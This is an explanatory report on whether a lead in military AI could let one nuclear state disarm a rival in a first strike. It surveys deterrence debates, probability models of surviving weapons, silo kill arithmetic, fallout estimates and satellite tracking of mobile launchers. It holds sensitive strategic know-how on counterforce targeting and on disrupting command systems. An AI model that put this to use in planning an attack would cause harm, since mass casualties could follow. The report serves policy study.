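# Unequal AI capability between nuclear states and the risk of a disarming first strike

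## What a disarming first strike must achieve, and where AI comes in

A disarming first strike is a nuclear attack that one state launches before its enemy has used any nuclear weapons, to leave that enemy unable to retaliate. Strategists call such a strike "splendid" if nothing survives it. No state has tried one. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and a common explanation for why none has used them on another is that the victim would still have enough left to retaliate. The worry that a state could prevent this retaliation is old, but artificial intelligence (AI) gives it a new form. A state far ahead of its rival in AI might find the rival's hidden weapons, cut them off from the leaders who command them, or shoot them down after launch.

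### Why the surviving weapons are the ones that matter

Deterrence means persuading an adversary that it would lose more than it could gain from an action. Before nuclear weapons, a country generally had to beat its enemy's army before it could inflict its worst damage on the enemy's cities. The economist Thomas Schelling saw that a nuclear state doesn't have to defeat the army first, a point that the political scientist James Fearon takes up in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Even a state that is losing on every front can destroy the winner's cities. Fearon judges North Korea quite safe from invasion, although its economy is tiny compared with that of the United States.

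Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Stockpile size alone is a poor measure of deterrence, because a surprise attack could destroy a thousand warheads on two airfields and miss fifty aboard a submarine at sea. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) quotes Schelling's test for a stable balance, which is whether either side, by striking first, could destroy the other's ability to strike back. If neither can, and both know it, the result is mutual assured destruction.

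Analysts disagree about how much of a nuclear arsenal must be able to survive a first strike in order to deter one. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a chapter from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes optimists who think even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because an attacker could not rule out a small chance of retaliation. In their view, an attacker would need to be nearly certain of preventing retaliation. Less optimistic analysts worry that some leaders might take the risk, particularly in a crisis.

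Planners use the term *counterforce* for attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities. The attacking weapons need not be nuclear. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, count precision missiles and AI-assisted surveillance among the systems with "counterforce potential". A state that could disarm its rival without suffering unacceptable retaliation would have nuclear primacy. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, notes that primacy would bring enormous bargaining power even if the state never fired a missile, because the threat alone would be credible. Damage limitation is the more modest aim of reducing the retaliation a state would suffer, without expecting to prevent all of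 it.

### The forces and their postures

According to Keir Lieber and Daryl Press in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), states protect nuclear weapons in three basic ways: hardening them, hiding them, or owning so many different ones that no attack could reach them all. Each kind of force relies on a different mix of these methods.

Silo missiles rely on hardening. The attacker knows where the silos are but has to land a warhead almost on top of each one, which used to be difficult. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017. Silos still have some advantages. They react faster than any other force, and their communications are the hardest to disrupt. They also use up the attacker's warheads. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative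 think tank that favours keeping America's silo missiles, argues that without them an enemy could destroy much of the American deterrent by hitting a few bomber and submarine bases.

Mobile launchers, the large vehicles that carry and fire ballistic missiles, are easy to destroy once found, so their crews hide them under netting, under bridges or in tunnels, and drive them from one hiding place to the next. Russia and China have mobile launchers, but the United States does not. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and the former White House official Nikita Lalwani explained in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that American politicians did not think the public would put up with nuclear missiles on the roads.

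Missile submarines are even harder to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, and the boats are so quiet that submarines have collided underwater without either crew hearing the other in time. One boat may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who misses a single submarine may have failed altogether. A submarine in port, however, is an easy target. Bombers are also easy to destroy on the runway, and their safety depends on taking off or scattering to other airfields before the attack arrives.

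Few nuclear states divide their warheads evenly among different kinds of launcher. Britain has only submarines. The United States has silos, submarines and bombers, but in 2024 Kristensen, Korda and colleagues counted roughly 970 of its 1,770 or so deployed warheads on submarine missiles, 400 on silo missiles and 300 at bomber bases.

An attacker could catch many more of these weapons in peacetime, when some submarines are in port, bombers are parked, and mobile launchers may be in their garrisons. In a crisis, a government can send all of them out. Some states keep part of their force ready at all times. Britain always has at least one submarine on patrol, and *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide are on missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

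High alert lets a state launch on warning, which means retaliating after it detects an attack but before the warheads land. Russia and the United States defend the practice by pointing to missiles with several warheads, each with its own target. One such missile could destroy up to ten silos, so a leader who waits may lose much of the silo force. China has traditionally stored most of its warheads apart from their launchers. That lowers the risk of a launch by mistake, but China would have to load those warheads while under attack before it could retaliate with them. But Kristensen and Korda think China may now have up to 34 warheads with its operational forces, and describe it as moving towards a more alert missile posture. India, which also stores warheads separately, may have begun to put a few on a submarine.

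### What the attacker has to do

A retaliatory warhead reaches the attacker's territory only if it survives the first strike, someone able to fire it receives or already holds an order to do so, and it gets past the attacker's defences. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani lists three corresponding ways to defeat a second strike: destroy the whole arsenal, disable the nuclear command system, or build missile defences good enough to stop the retaliation.

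Any one of these would be enough in principle, but each is so hard to achieve alone that a serious plan would combine them, and each part could then be less effective than it would need to be on its own. Lalwani says American missile defences would probably work against a lone intercontinental missile, but their success rate would fall dramatically against a barrage. If a first strike had already left only a handful of missiles to intercept, the same defences would have an easier task. Interfering with the command system could also help. Winter-Levy suggests that its main use might be to buy time for the attacker to keep hunting for submarines and launchers while the victim's leaders struggle to get an order out.

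Delay has limits as a strategy, because the weapons are still there when it ends. Some states have also arranged to retaliate even if their leaders are dead. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister for the captain to open if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter. By most accounts, it would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and headquarters did not answer.

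Pimpale sets out the attacker's job as a list of things to achieve together:

- keep the victim from launching on warning, by arriving too fast or by disabling the warning;
- find and destroy the submarines;
- find and destroy the mobile launchers;
- destroy the silos;
- intercept the missiles that survive;
- overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons at all.

The list should also include bombers. The last item is a political question that can't be settled with sensors or missiles, although Pimpale thinks more accurate, lower-yield weapons could make a leader less reluctant to strike by reducing the expected deaths.

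Most of the difficulty lies in hitting all the targets at once. A land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and after the first explosion every surviving crew would know what was happening. An attacker therefore gains very little if it can track submarines one day and launchers another. It has to hit both, along with the silos and airfields, within the same few minutes.

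### Three forms of AI gap

An AI gap is the lead one state has over another in AI it can put to military use, measured in capability or in time. Such a lead could affect the nuclear balance in three ways, which differ considerably in how fast they work and how much a rival would see.

One route is to make better use of intelligence that a state already collects. The United States probably has more satellite images, intercepted signals and aircraft data than its analysts can get through, Winter-Levy says, and China has driven its launchers through Beijing on parade, which provides plenty of pictures for training an algorithm. Software trained on this material could shrink the area an attacker has to search. It needs no new satellites or missiles, so it could take effect about as quickly as a military can install it and learn to trust it. The change would be almost invisible to the rival, which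 would see the same satellites overhead as the year before. But this route depends on what the sensors record, and a state that suspects its rival of reading the data well can try to spoil it.

Better cyber operations could arrive just as fast, and they are designed to be secret. AI might help an attacker get into command networks, blind early-warning systems or delay orders. Pimpale doubts that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but suggests that an attacker could confuse or slow one, citing how well Anthropic's AI model Mythos finds software vulnerabilities. Such gains may not last, because the defender can find the intrusion and patch the vulnerability, perhaps with its own AI. Fearon adds that disabled communications come back, so a physical attack would have to follow quickly.

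Faster weapons research and production is the slowest route, but it could have the largest effect. AI would design and help build new hardware, such as radar satellites, underwater drones and interceptors. Pimpale argues that this could cut the cost of developing and making military equipment about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The buildup would be hard to conceal, because other states notice satellite launches and missile tests, and large factories are difficult to hide. A rival would therefore have years to respond, if it could afford to.

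How much a lead of a given length helps therefore depends on the route. A twelve-month lead might help a great deal in image analysis but very little in missile defence, where systems take years to build. The table draws on Pimpale and the 80,000 Hours interview to show which of the attacker's tasks each form of advantage affects.

| Task | Better processing of intelligence | Better cyber operations | Faster research and production |
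|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile launchers | Shrinks the area to search | Buys time for the search | More radar satellites |
| Submarines | Combines faint signals from many sensors | Might reach the systems a navy uses to track and contact its own boats | Satellites and underwater drones |
| Silos | Adds little, since their positions are known | Might delay a launch on warning | Faster and more accurate missiles |
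| Command system | Helps to track mobile command posts | Might blind warning systems or hold up orders | Better anti-satellite weapons |
| Surviving missiles | Helps to tell warheads from decoys | Adds little if crews program missiles before launch | Cheaper interceptors in large numbers |

### A separate question, and the dispute itself

Much of the public argument about AI and nuclear weapons is about whether a machine should ever decide, or help to decide, to launch them. The classic warning comes from 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) treats that danger separately from the danger that AI surveillance will expose launchers and submarines. The remedies also differ. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi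 Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but both countries could fully honour that agreement while one of them learned to track every missile the other owned. As far as outsiders can tell, nuclear command systems now use AI mostly for support tasks, such as predicting maintenance needs and running training simulators. The two dangers are still connected, because a state that doubts its weapons would survive a first strike has more reason to hand part of the launch process to machines.

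Pimpale says a large enough lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, goes further and expects AI far more capable than humans to locate an enemy's arsenal and disable it with billions of tiny drones, according to Goldstein and Salib's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025). Goldstein and Salib are themselves unsure about this. Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that any attacker could be confident enough of success. Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation argues that AI may do more for deception than for detection, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. Lieber and Press take a middle position, as do Chernavskikh and Palayer. They expect large, varied arsenals to stay fairly safe while small ones become harder to protect, though Lieber and Press were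 writing more about sensors and accuracy than about AI.

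## The arithmetic of surviving weapons

An attacker that has to hit every weapon within a few minutes will want to know how likely it is to miss one. A simple probability model gives a rough answer and shows why the same attack could succeed against a small arsenal but not a large one.

### The basic model

Suppose the victim has N weapons, each with probability p of surviving the attack. On average, Np weapons survive. If the weapons' fates are independent, the chance that none survives is (1 − p)ᴺ, since the attacker has to succeed against all N.

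If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying any given weapon, so that p is 0.05, its chance of destroying all of them is about 36 percent for 20 weapons, 4.6 percent for 60, and practically zero for 600.

If the attacker also has a missile defence that stops 80 percent of the surviving weapons, each weapon's probability of surviving the strike and then getting past the defence is 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01. That interception rate is generous by the standard of today's interceptors.

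| Weapons before the attack | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives | Average number getting past the defence | Chance that none gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 36% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 60 | 3 | 4.6% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 600 | 30 | practically zero | 6 | 0.2% |

The attacker is equally skilled in every row, but only the owner of 600 weapons can be fairly sure of hitting back. To be 90 percent sure of destroying every weapon without help from a defence, the attacker would have to keep each weapon's chance of surviving to about 1 in 190 if there were 20 weapons, and about 1 in 5,700 if there were 600.

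Much of what AI might add to a first strike would come from lowering p, the chance that any one weapon survives. For example, if better radar tracking of launchers cut p from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, the attacker's chance of destroying all 20 weapons in a small arsenal would rise from 36 to 60 percent, even with no missile defence. Against 60 weapons it would rise from 4.6 to 22 percent, and against 600 it would still be negligible. These values of p are only illustrations. At most a few governments could estimate the real ones, and perhaps even they could not.

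### Weapons that share a fate

The model's weakest assumption is that each weapon's survival is independent of the others'. Warheads on the same submarine survive or are lost together. If the 60 warheads from the table are carried on three submarines, 20 to a boat, and each boat has a 5 percent chance of escaping, the average number of surviving warheads is still three. But the chance that none survives rises from 4.6 percent to about 86 percent, because the attacker has to destroy only three submarines rather than 60 separate weapons.

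When this attack fails, though, at least 20 warheads are left. The missile defence that helped so much before has only about a 1 percent chance of stopping all 20, so adding it improves the attacker's overall odds by just a fraction of a percentage point. A real submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

If the attacker finds a hundred dispersed launchers with the same satellites and software, decoys or false data that fool the system could also spoil every estimate at once. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the victim has deceived the whole network, and that the attack fails if so. The attacker's confidence can then never exceed 90 percent, however small p is the rest of the time, and the 82 percent in the table falls to 74 percent. More satellites of the same type wouldn't help much if the same trick works on all of them. The attacker would need a source of information that fails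 for different reasons, and it would still have to guess the chance of deception.

*The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) makes the same point about missiles. If an error varies randomly from one warhead to the next, an attack with 2,000 warheads is like 2,000 rolls of a die, and the average result is quite predictable. If all the warheads share the error, the attack is like a single roll, and the result is hard to predict. Such an error might come from a mistake in mapping the target area, the winds above it, or a slightly wrong model of the earth's gravity along the flight path. Peacetime tests over a different route may not reveal it.

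Shared errors can hurt the defender as well. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) describes concealment as a "fail deadly" strategy. Once an enemy works out how to find hidden weapons, a whole arsenal could become vulnerable almost overnight, and its owner might not know. Six hundred weapons that all depend on one way of hiding are therefore much less safe than the table suggests.

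### Hitting a silo

The attacker knows where the silos are, so p depends mainly on whether the missile works, how close the warhead lands, how powerful it is and how much blast the silo can withstand. Analysts combine the warhead's power and the silo's strength into a lethal radius, the distance within which the explosion would destroy the silo. They measure accuracy by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle within which half the warheads would land. A warhead that works destroys the silo with probability 1 − 0.5^(R²/C²), where R is the lethal radius and C is the CEP.

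Bunn and Tsipis considered a Soviet warhead of about half a megaton, with a lethal radius of roughly 300 metres against an American silo and a CEP of 250 metres. It would have a 63 percent chance of destroying the silo. Doubling the yield would raise that chance to about 80 percent, while halving the CEP would raise it to 98 percent. Accuracy matters more because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield, so a warhead would need eight times the yield to match the effect of halving the CEP.

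Missiles also break down. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that if a quarter of them failed, an attack with two warheads per silo would destroy 72 percent of America's 1,000 Minuteman silos. This was close to the official American estimate. The danger of such an attack became known as the "window of vulnerability", and fear of it helped to justify new American missiles. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) describes how that fear contributed to a particularly dangerous phase of the arms race.

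Bunn and Tsipis thought the official calculation made the attack look too easy. They asked what would happen if the attacker's estimates were a little wrong:

- accuracy 10 percent worse than in tests would cut the share of silos destroyed from 72 to 66 percent;
- silos 20 percent stronger than expected would cut it to 68 percent;
- interference between the attacker's own warheads would cut it to 65 percent, or to 56 percent if some American missiles escaped between the two waves.

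If every factor considered went against the attacker, the attack would destroy only 45 percent of the silos, even without a large shared aiming error. A third warhead for each silo would raise that to 57 percent, but the Soviet Union would use 1,000 more warheads to destroy about 250 American ones. Silo strength was perhaps the hardest number to estimate, because no test had ever exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion.

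Missiles have become much more accurate since then. In 1985, according to Lieber and Press, a warhead on an American land-based missile had about a 54 percent chance of destroying a silo built to withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch. By 2017 the chance was 74 percent. It rose much more steeply for submarine missiles, reaching 80 percent in 2017 with the larger of two available warheads. Their Belfer Center paper gives 90 percent, probably because this longer paper makes the traditional assumption that 80 percent of missiles work. Lieber and Press think more than 90 percent do.

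Small differences in these figures matter a great deal when an attacker can aim several warheads at each silo. A silo targeted by two warheads from the 1985 land-based missile has a 0.46 × 0.46, or 21 percent, chance of surviving, so about 42 of 200 silos would survive on average. Three warheads per silo, each with a 90 percent chance of destroying it, would leave an average of 0.2 silos.

Cold War planners didn't simply use more warheads mainly because of fratricide, the tendency of one nuclear explosion to destroy or deflect the next warhead coming in. Dust from an explosion near the ground can wreck a warhead that flies through it, and takes about 20 minutes to settle. Lieber and Press argue that this matters mostly when a warhead lands too far away to destroy the silo but still throws up dust that shields it. Warheads that malfunction generally don't explode near the target. As accuracy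 improves, near misses become rare, so a third warhead becomes worth sending. If a missile fails during launch, planners can also assign its target to a spare. In the model, aiming two of the most capable submarine warheads at each silo, with spares to replace launch failures, would be expected to destroy all 200 silos.

A silo may still survive when the expected number of survivors rounds to zero. In the example with three warheads per silo, the average is 0.2 survivors, but the basic formula gives about an 18 percent chance that at least one silo is left, before allowing for any shared error. Lieber and Press say that their results are "simply the output of a model" and that a real attack would also depend on the attacker's skill, its intelligence and whether the victim launched on warning. Leitenberg (2026) objects more generally to treating counterforce capability as something a state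 either has or lacks. It depends on both sides' forces and on what has already happened to them, including whether the attacker has just suffered a counterforce attack.

### A model of a whole attack

*The End of MAD?* (Lieber and Press, 2006) is the best-known attempt to work through an entire disarming strike. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction. Using a simple model of a nuclear exchange, Lieber and Press concluded that the United States was close to nuclear primacy and could "conceivably" destroy the long-range arsenals of Russia and China. They attributed this to improved American weapons, the decay of Russia's force and China's very slow modernisation, none of which involved AI.

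The modeled attack on Russia used 2,890 American nuclear weapons against 799 targets, between three and four per target. Lieber and Press assumed a complete surprise in peacetime, with Russian submarines in port, bombers crowded on a few runways and mobile missiles in their garrisons. They also assumed that the United States had prepared its forces without Russia noticing and that Russia did not launch before the first warheads arrived. They thought such a surprise attack had a reasonable chance of working, but did not expect an attack to work if Russia had put its forces on alert.

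*The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* by Lantis, Sauer and colleagues (2007), published in *International Security*, contains letters from three scholars replying to Lieber and Press, along with Lieber and Press's answer. James Wirtz of the Naval Postgraduate School objected that the assumptions decided the outcome. An analyst who assumes that Russia can neither see the attack coming nor fire in time, he argued, has assumed a splendid first strike by the United States before doing any calculation.

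Lieber and Press answered that they had tested many values for the accuracy and reliability of American weapons. That is a fair reply to the charge that they had assumed perfect weapons, but it doesn't address how Russia might react. Russia either notices the attack or doesn't, and the outcome affects all 799 targets together. Extra warheads can make up for an American missile that fails, but they can't destroy missiles that Russia has already fired.

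Wirtz also argued that Russia's weapons may be vulnerable in quiet times, when an American president has little reason to attack them. In a crisis the president might be tempted, but by then Russia would have sent submarines to sea and moved launchers out of their garrisons. Even a few such moves would greatly improve Russia's chance of retaliating. Lieber and Press replied that great powers don't usually leave themselves open to surprise attack in the hope of fixing the problem later, and that Russian crews who rarely went on patrol were losing the skills needed to stay hidden. They also thought China's long-range force was too small and weak for an alert to make much difference.

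Wirtz's argument seems right about Russia as long as dispersed weapons are hard to find. If AI made them easy to track, a crisis would no longer remove the chance of a disarming strike. AI hasn't done this yet, and recent scenarios still rely on surprise. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale says that the 2006 paper made several optimistic assumptions, but regards a peacetime attack "out of the blue" as the most technically feasible kind in the 2030s. In such an attack, only a few submarines at sea would be hard to find.

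Lieber and Press also made their case in a 2006 *Foreign Affairs* article, *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy*, which caused an uproar in Russia. Safranchuk (2006), in *Beyond MAD*, reported that Russian commentators found the article's logic flawed and its methods questionable, and thought it irresponsible because of its effect on relations with the United States.

Jeffrey Lantis, a political scientist at the College of Wooster, doubted that primacy was worth much even if the United States had it. It already had overwhelming nuclear superiority over Iraq, Iran and North Korea, he noted, and none of them had done what Washington wanted. Lieber and Press replied by citing the Berlin and Cuba crises of 1958 to 1962, in which they believe American superiority helped make the Soviet Union back down. The cases differ in how much was at stake. A nuclear threat is hard to believe in a dispute over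 inspections or enrichment, but easier when a great power thinks its vital interests are in danger.

### Fallout and the number of dead

A leader who expected to destroy every enemy weapon might still decide against a first strike because of how many people it would kill. Wirtz, drawing on an older study of an attack on Soviet forces, estimated that the strike in the 2006 scenario would probably kill or injure around 25 million Russians.

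Lieber and Press argued in 2017 that accuracy could reduce such numbers drastically. An attacker with an inaccurate weapon needs a powerful warhead, exploded close to the ground, to destroy a hardened target. The fireball sucks up debris, which mixes with radioactive material and comes down as fallout, possibly far away. A more accurate weapon can destroy the same target with a weaker warhead, exploded high enough to avoid most of the fallout. They calculated that the largest warhead that can do this against a silo built to withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch has a yield of about 0.35 kilotons, far less than the Hiroshima bomb. For the softer shelters that protect some mobile launchers, the limit is 50 kilotons.

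One study used unclassified US Defense Department software to simulate two attacks on five hypothetical hardened sites in North Korea. The first used ten 455-kiloton warheads exploding at ground level, and the second used twenty 0.3-kiloton guided bombs exploding in the air. The warheads had more than 700 times the total explosive power of the bombs, but both attacks had a better than 95 percent chance of destroying each site. In the simulation, the warheads killed millions of people across the Korean Peninsula. Deaths from the bombs were comparable to those from a conventional military operation, provided the sites were outside cities.

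Lieber and Press warn against relying on the exact results because wind could change the fallout pattern, but the contrast is so large that wind hardly affects it. The calculation also covers only five sites, much less than a full arsenal, and assumes that the attacker knows exactly where they are. Aircraft would have to deliver the small bombs, making it hard to hit every target within a few minutes.

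Shared errors also matter more with small weapons. Bunn and Tsipis found that a common aiming error of less than about 100 metres would barely matter to a half-megaton warhead, because its lethal radius was 300 metres. At 0.3 kilotons, the same cube-root rule gives a lethal radius of about 20 to 25 metres, so a common error of 100 metres would make every bomb miss. An attacker that uses small weapons to kill fewer people therefore accepts a greater risk of leaving enemy weapons intact, until its information about the targets is extremely precise.

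### Two lost cities or twenty

The calculations so far have treated any surviving weapon as a failure for the attacker. Whether a real leader would see it that way is perhaps the most important disagreement in the debate.

Tom Sauer of the University of Antwerp argued in the 2007 exchange that "one accurate and invulnerable nuclear weapon" is enough to deter. He could hardly imagine a threat to American interests so serious that a president would accept the certain loss of a major city to remove it. It would therefore make no real difference whether the enemy could retaliate with one weapon or a hundred. China, for example, had lived for decades with an arsenal only a small fraction the size of America's. Wirtz thought that even a remote chance of retaliation would deter all but the most reckless leaders.

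Lieber and Press replied that leaders have often risked losing more than one city. Germany went to war in 1914 and lost more than two million people. Japan attacked the United States, a much richer and more populous country, in 1941, and the United States burned more than sixty Japanese cities before dropping the atomic bombs. During the 1950s, American plans called for a huge nuclear attack on the Communist countries if a Soviet invasion of Europe seemed imminent, although leaders could not rule out a Soviet bomb reaching the United States. Lieber and Press say that those plans changed only when American leaders expected that enough Soviet weapons would survive the attack to destroy several cities.

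The world wars are weak evidence for this, because leaders had not necessarily agreed in advance to the losses their countries suffered. Many of them hoped for a quick victory, whereas a president planning a first strike would know that a surviving missile could destroy a city within the hour. The plans of the 1950s are better evidence, because they show leaders preparing to act despite a known nuclear risk, though no president ever had to carry them out.

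Much also depends on what the leader thinks will happen without a first strike. In peacetime, a leader who strikes first and loses two cities could have lost none by waiting, so Sauer's view looks very strong. A leader convinced that the enemy is about to launch may instead see a choice between losing two cities and losing twenty, and start to see damage limitation as a duty. According to Lieber and Press, John F. Kennedy asked the military at the height of the 1961 Berlin crisis whether the United States could still disarm the Soviet Union without suffering retaliation.

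In the basic model, an attacker's chance of success depends heavily on how many weapons its leader would accept getting through. With the strike and the 80 percent defence from the table, an attacker facing 60 weapons has a 55 percent chance that none gets through. If it would accept up to two, its chance of success rises to about 98 percent. Against 600 weapons, the same tolerance raises the chance only from 0.2 percent to about 6 percent. Pimpale similarly argues that willingness to lose "a city or two" largely determines what would count as success, and that missile defence matters because it lets an attacker succeed despite an imperfect strike.

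That extra tolerance helps an attacker much less if weapons survive in groups. If the attacker misses one of the three submarines in the earlier example, an average of four of its 20 warheads would get through the same defence. If the submarine were fully loaded with 200 warheads, about 40 would get through. An older study that Wirtz cites estimated that 100 one-megaton warheads, aimed to kill as many people as possible, could quickly kill between 25 and 66 million people in the United States. A leader willing to risk two cities would still have to judge whether the most likely mistake would destroy two cities or dozens.

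## Finding mobile missile launchers

Mobile launchers are easy to destroy once found, so their survival depends mainly on the attacker not knowing where they are. In peacetime the attacker often knows, because Russia and China keep their launchers in garrisons, and Pimpale calls the problem "trivial" against a country that has had no warning. Launchers become difficult to find once their crews have driven them out of the garrisons, as they would in a crisis. A state that stopped trusting its submarines might keep its launchers on patrol all the time.

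### From the first image to the explosion

To destroy a launcher in the field, an attacker has to collect images or signals, recognise the launcher in them, track it, relay its position, and strike before it moves away. AI greatly speeds up some of these steps but does little to speed up others.

Collecting data on launchers depends on hardware. Satellites would have to do most of the collection, because Russian and Chinese air defences could shoot down most drones. Ordinary cameras need daylight and clear skies. Synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed picture from echoes gathered as the satellite moves, works at night and through cloud. But Pimpale estimates that radar satellites currently pass over a given region only about once every 30 minutes, and better software can't shorten that interval. The United States and China are both working towards continuous radar coverage, and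 the first American satellites designed to follow moving vehicles are due for launch in 2028.

Space radar also has limits in each of its three modes, according to The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021). One mode detects only moving targets, so it misses parked launchers. Another covers only a small area at a time.

AI helps most with recognition. RAND's *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* explains that moving-target radar displays every vehicle above a set speed, so on a working day it shows a great many lorries. Software can check them far faster than human analysts, but it has to be extremely precise because launchers are so rare. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and a million lorries. A program that labelled every vehicle "not a launcher" would be right 99.99 percent of the time but would find none of the launchers. A better program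 might recognise 95 of the launchers and wrongly flag only one lorry in a thousand. Its list would still contain about 1,000 lorries alongside the 95 launchers.

Loss (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, describes how the same imbalance affects training. A program trained on few real pictures of launchers tends to miss them, but if its designers add artificial pictures, it may start flagging lorries that merely look similar. Loss also argued that a picture shows a vehicle's appearance but not its function, and that AI was poor at working out one from the other. That objection is much weaker now because image recognition has improved enormously since 2019. Loss's point that nobody can fully test such a system without using it on the real problem has held up better. Even if the system scored perfectly in exercises, the attacker wouldn't know from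 that how crews will hide in a crisis.

Keeping track of a launcher is harder than finding it once. When a radar satellite returns half an hour later, the software must identify which vehicle now on the road is the one it recorded earlier. AI can fill some of the gap between passes with other sources. Pimpale suggests that on roads shared with civilians, an attacker might even use dashboard camera footage taken from social media or stolen by hacking. These sources would give only scattered sightings.

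The last steps are sending the position to a weapon and getting the weapon there. Transmission can be quick, but someone still has to order the attack, and faster image analysis by AI does not shorten the missile's flight. A missile launched on a low trajectory from a submarine near the coast could reach an inland target in under 10 minutes, while one launched from another continent would take almost 30.

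### How delay becomes area

If a launcher can drive at speed v in any direction, after a delay of t it could be anywhere in a circle with radius vt and area π(vt)². Halving the delay therefore cuts the area to a quarter, and doubling the launcher's speed makes the area four times as large.

The table below is for a launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour from where a satellite last recorded it. The times are illustrative, as is the assumption that one warhead can destroy any launcher within an area of 30 square kilometres.

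| | Slow analysis | Fast analysis | Fast analysis and continuous radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since the last image | 15 min | 15 min | 0 min |
| Recognising the launcher | 30 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| Ordering the strike | 5 min | 5 min | 5 min |
| Missile flight | 10 min | 10 min | 10 min |
| Total delay | 60 min | 31 min | 16 min |
| Area the launcher could be in | 5,030 km² | 1,340 km² | 360 km² |
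| Warheads needed to cover it | 168 | 45 | 12 |

Faster analysis alone reduces the area an attacker must bombard by almost three-quarters. It cannot reduce the area further, because even instant recognition would leave a delay of 30 minutes. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says AI could perhaps shrink this area by orders of magnitude. In this example, it shrinks more than tenfold only when the attacker also has continuous radar.

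Destroying a large force of mobile launchers would still take a daunting number of warheads. Covering the possible positions of 100 launchers would take about 4,500 warheads with fast analysis, or 1,200 if the attacker also had continuous radar coverage. The United States has roughly 1,770 deployed warheads, and it would need many of them to strike silos and bases.

A real launcher could reach only part of the circle. On a single road through a valley, the stretch it could have reached grows only in proportion to the delay, and after 31 minutes it would be somewhere along about 41 kilometres of road. An attacker could also stop the missile's flight time from adding to the delay if satellites tracked the launcher without interruption, a working link sent updates to the missile, and the warhead could steer late in its flight.

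### Studies of the search

In their 2017 article, Lieber and Press used North Korea to show how exposed mobile launchers had become. They mapped the country's roads and calculated what share of them radar could cover. Twenty radar satellites could make up to 50 passes a day, each covering at least 90 percent of the roads. Adding four drones outside North Korean airspace and four inside it would keep about 97 percent of the roads under continuous coverage.

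Fifty evenly spaced passes would leave gaps of about 29 minutes, long enough for a launcher to drive 19 kilometres at the speed in the table, so the calculation depends heavily on the drones, which are also the hardest part to repeat over Russia or China. Loss objects that the calculation assumes the attacker recognises every launcher the sensors cover, which ignores the problem of telling launchers from lorries. Even if 97 percent coverage gave the attacker an independent 97 percent chance of finding each launcher, the chance of finding every one of 20 launchers would be only 54 percent. Crews could lower that chance by using the roads the radar can't cover or by staying in a tunnel.

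In *Hide and Seek* (2021), a doctoral thesis at MIT, Thomas MacDonald designed sets of radar satellites and simulated how often each would detect mobile launchers. The model then estimated how uncertain an attacker would be about each launcher's position and how many explosions it would take to cover the area where it could be. MacDonald ran the model against two forces based on real arsenals, one belonging to a power equal to the attacker and one to a weaker power. Tracking the launchers took 50 or more satellites, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars, and the defender could then defeat the system with measures that were cheap or already available.

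The difference from the North Korean calculation comes largely from how the crews behave. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald, 2023) argues that most earlier work implicitly assumes that crews operate their launchers badly. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a competent crew can park under cover before each one arrives and drive only in the gaps. The paper concludes that simple habits like these are enough to protect mobile missiles today. They also reduce the advantage of better AI, because software can't recognise a launcher that was under a roof when the satellite took its picture.

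*Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) examined whether a radar system that the United States was then proposing could track the launchers of China's DF-31 missile. Li doubted that it could track them persistently if China took simple countermeasures, but did not think their survival was guaranteed, because the American arsenal was so large. An attacker with enough warheads can partly make up for not knowing exactly where the launchers are by bombarding a wider area.

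Pimpale accepts most of MacDonald's countermeasures but still considers launchers easier to find than submarines. Hiding between passes stops working as the gap between satellites approaches zero. The attacker could shorten the apparent gaps further by launching dummy satellites, since the crews would have to take cover from those too. If AI made satellites much cheaper, a price of a few hundred billion dollars would no longer rule the system out. This answers MacDonald's point about cost but not the one about countermeasures, which work equally well against cheaper satellites.

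### The hunt for Iraq's Scuds

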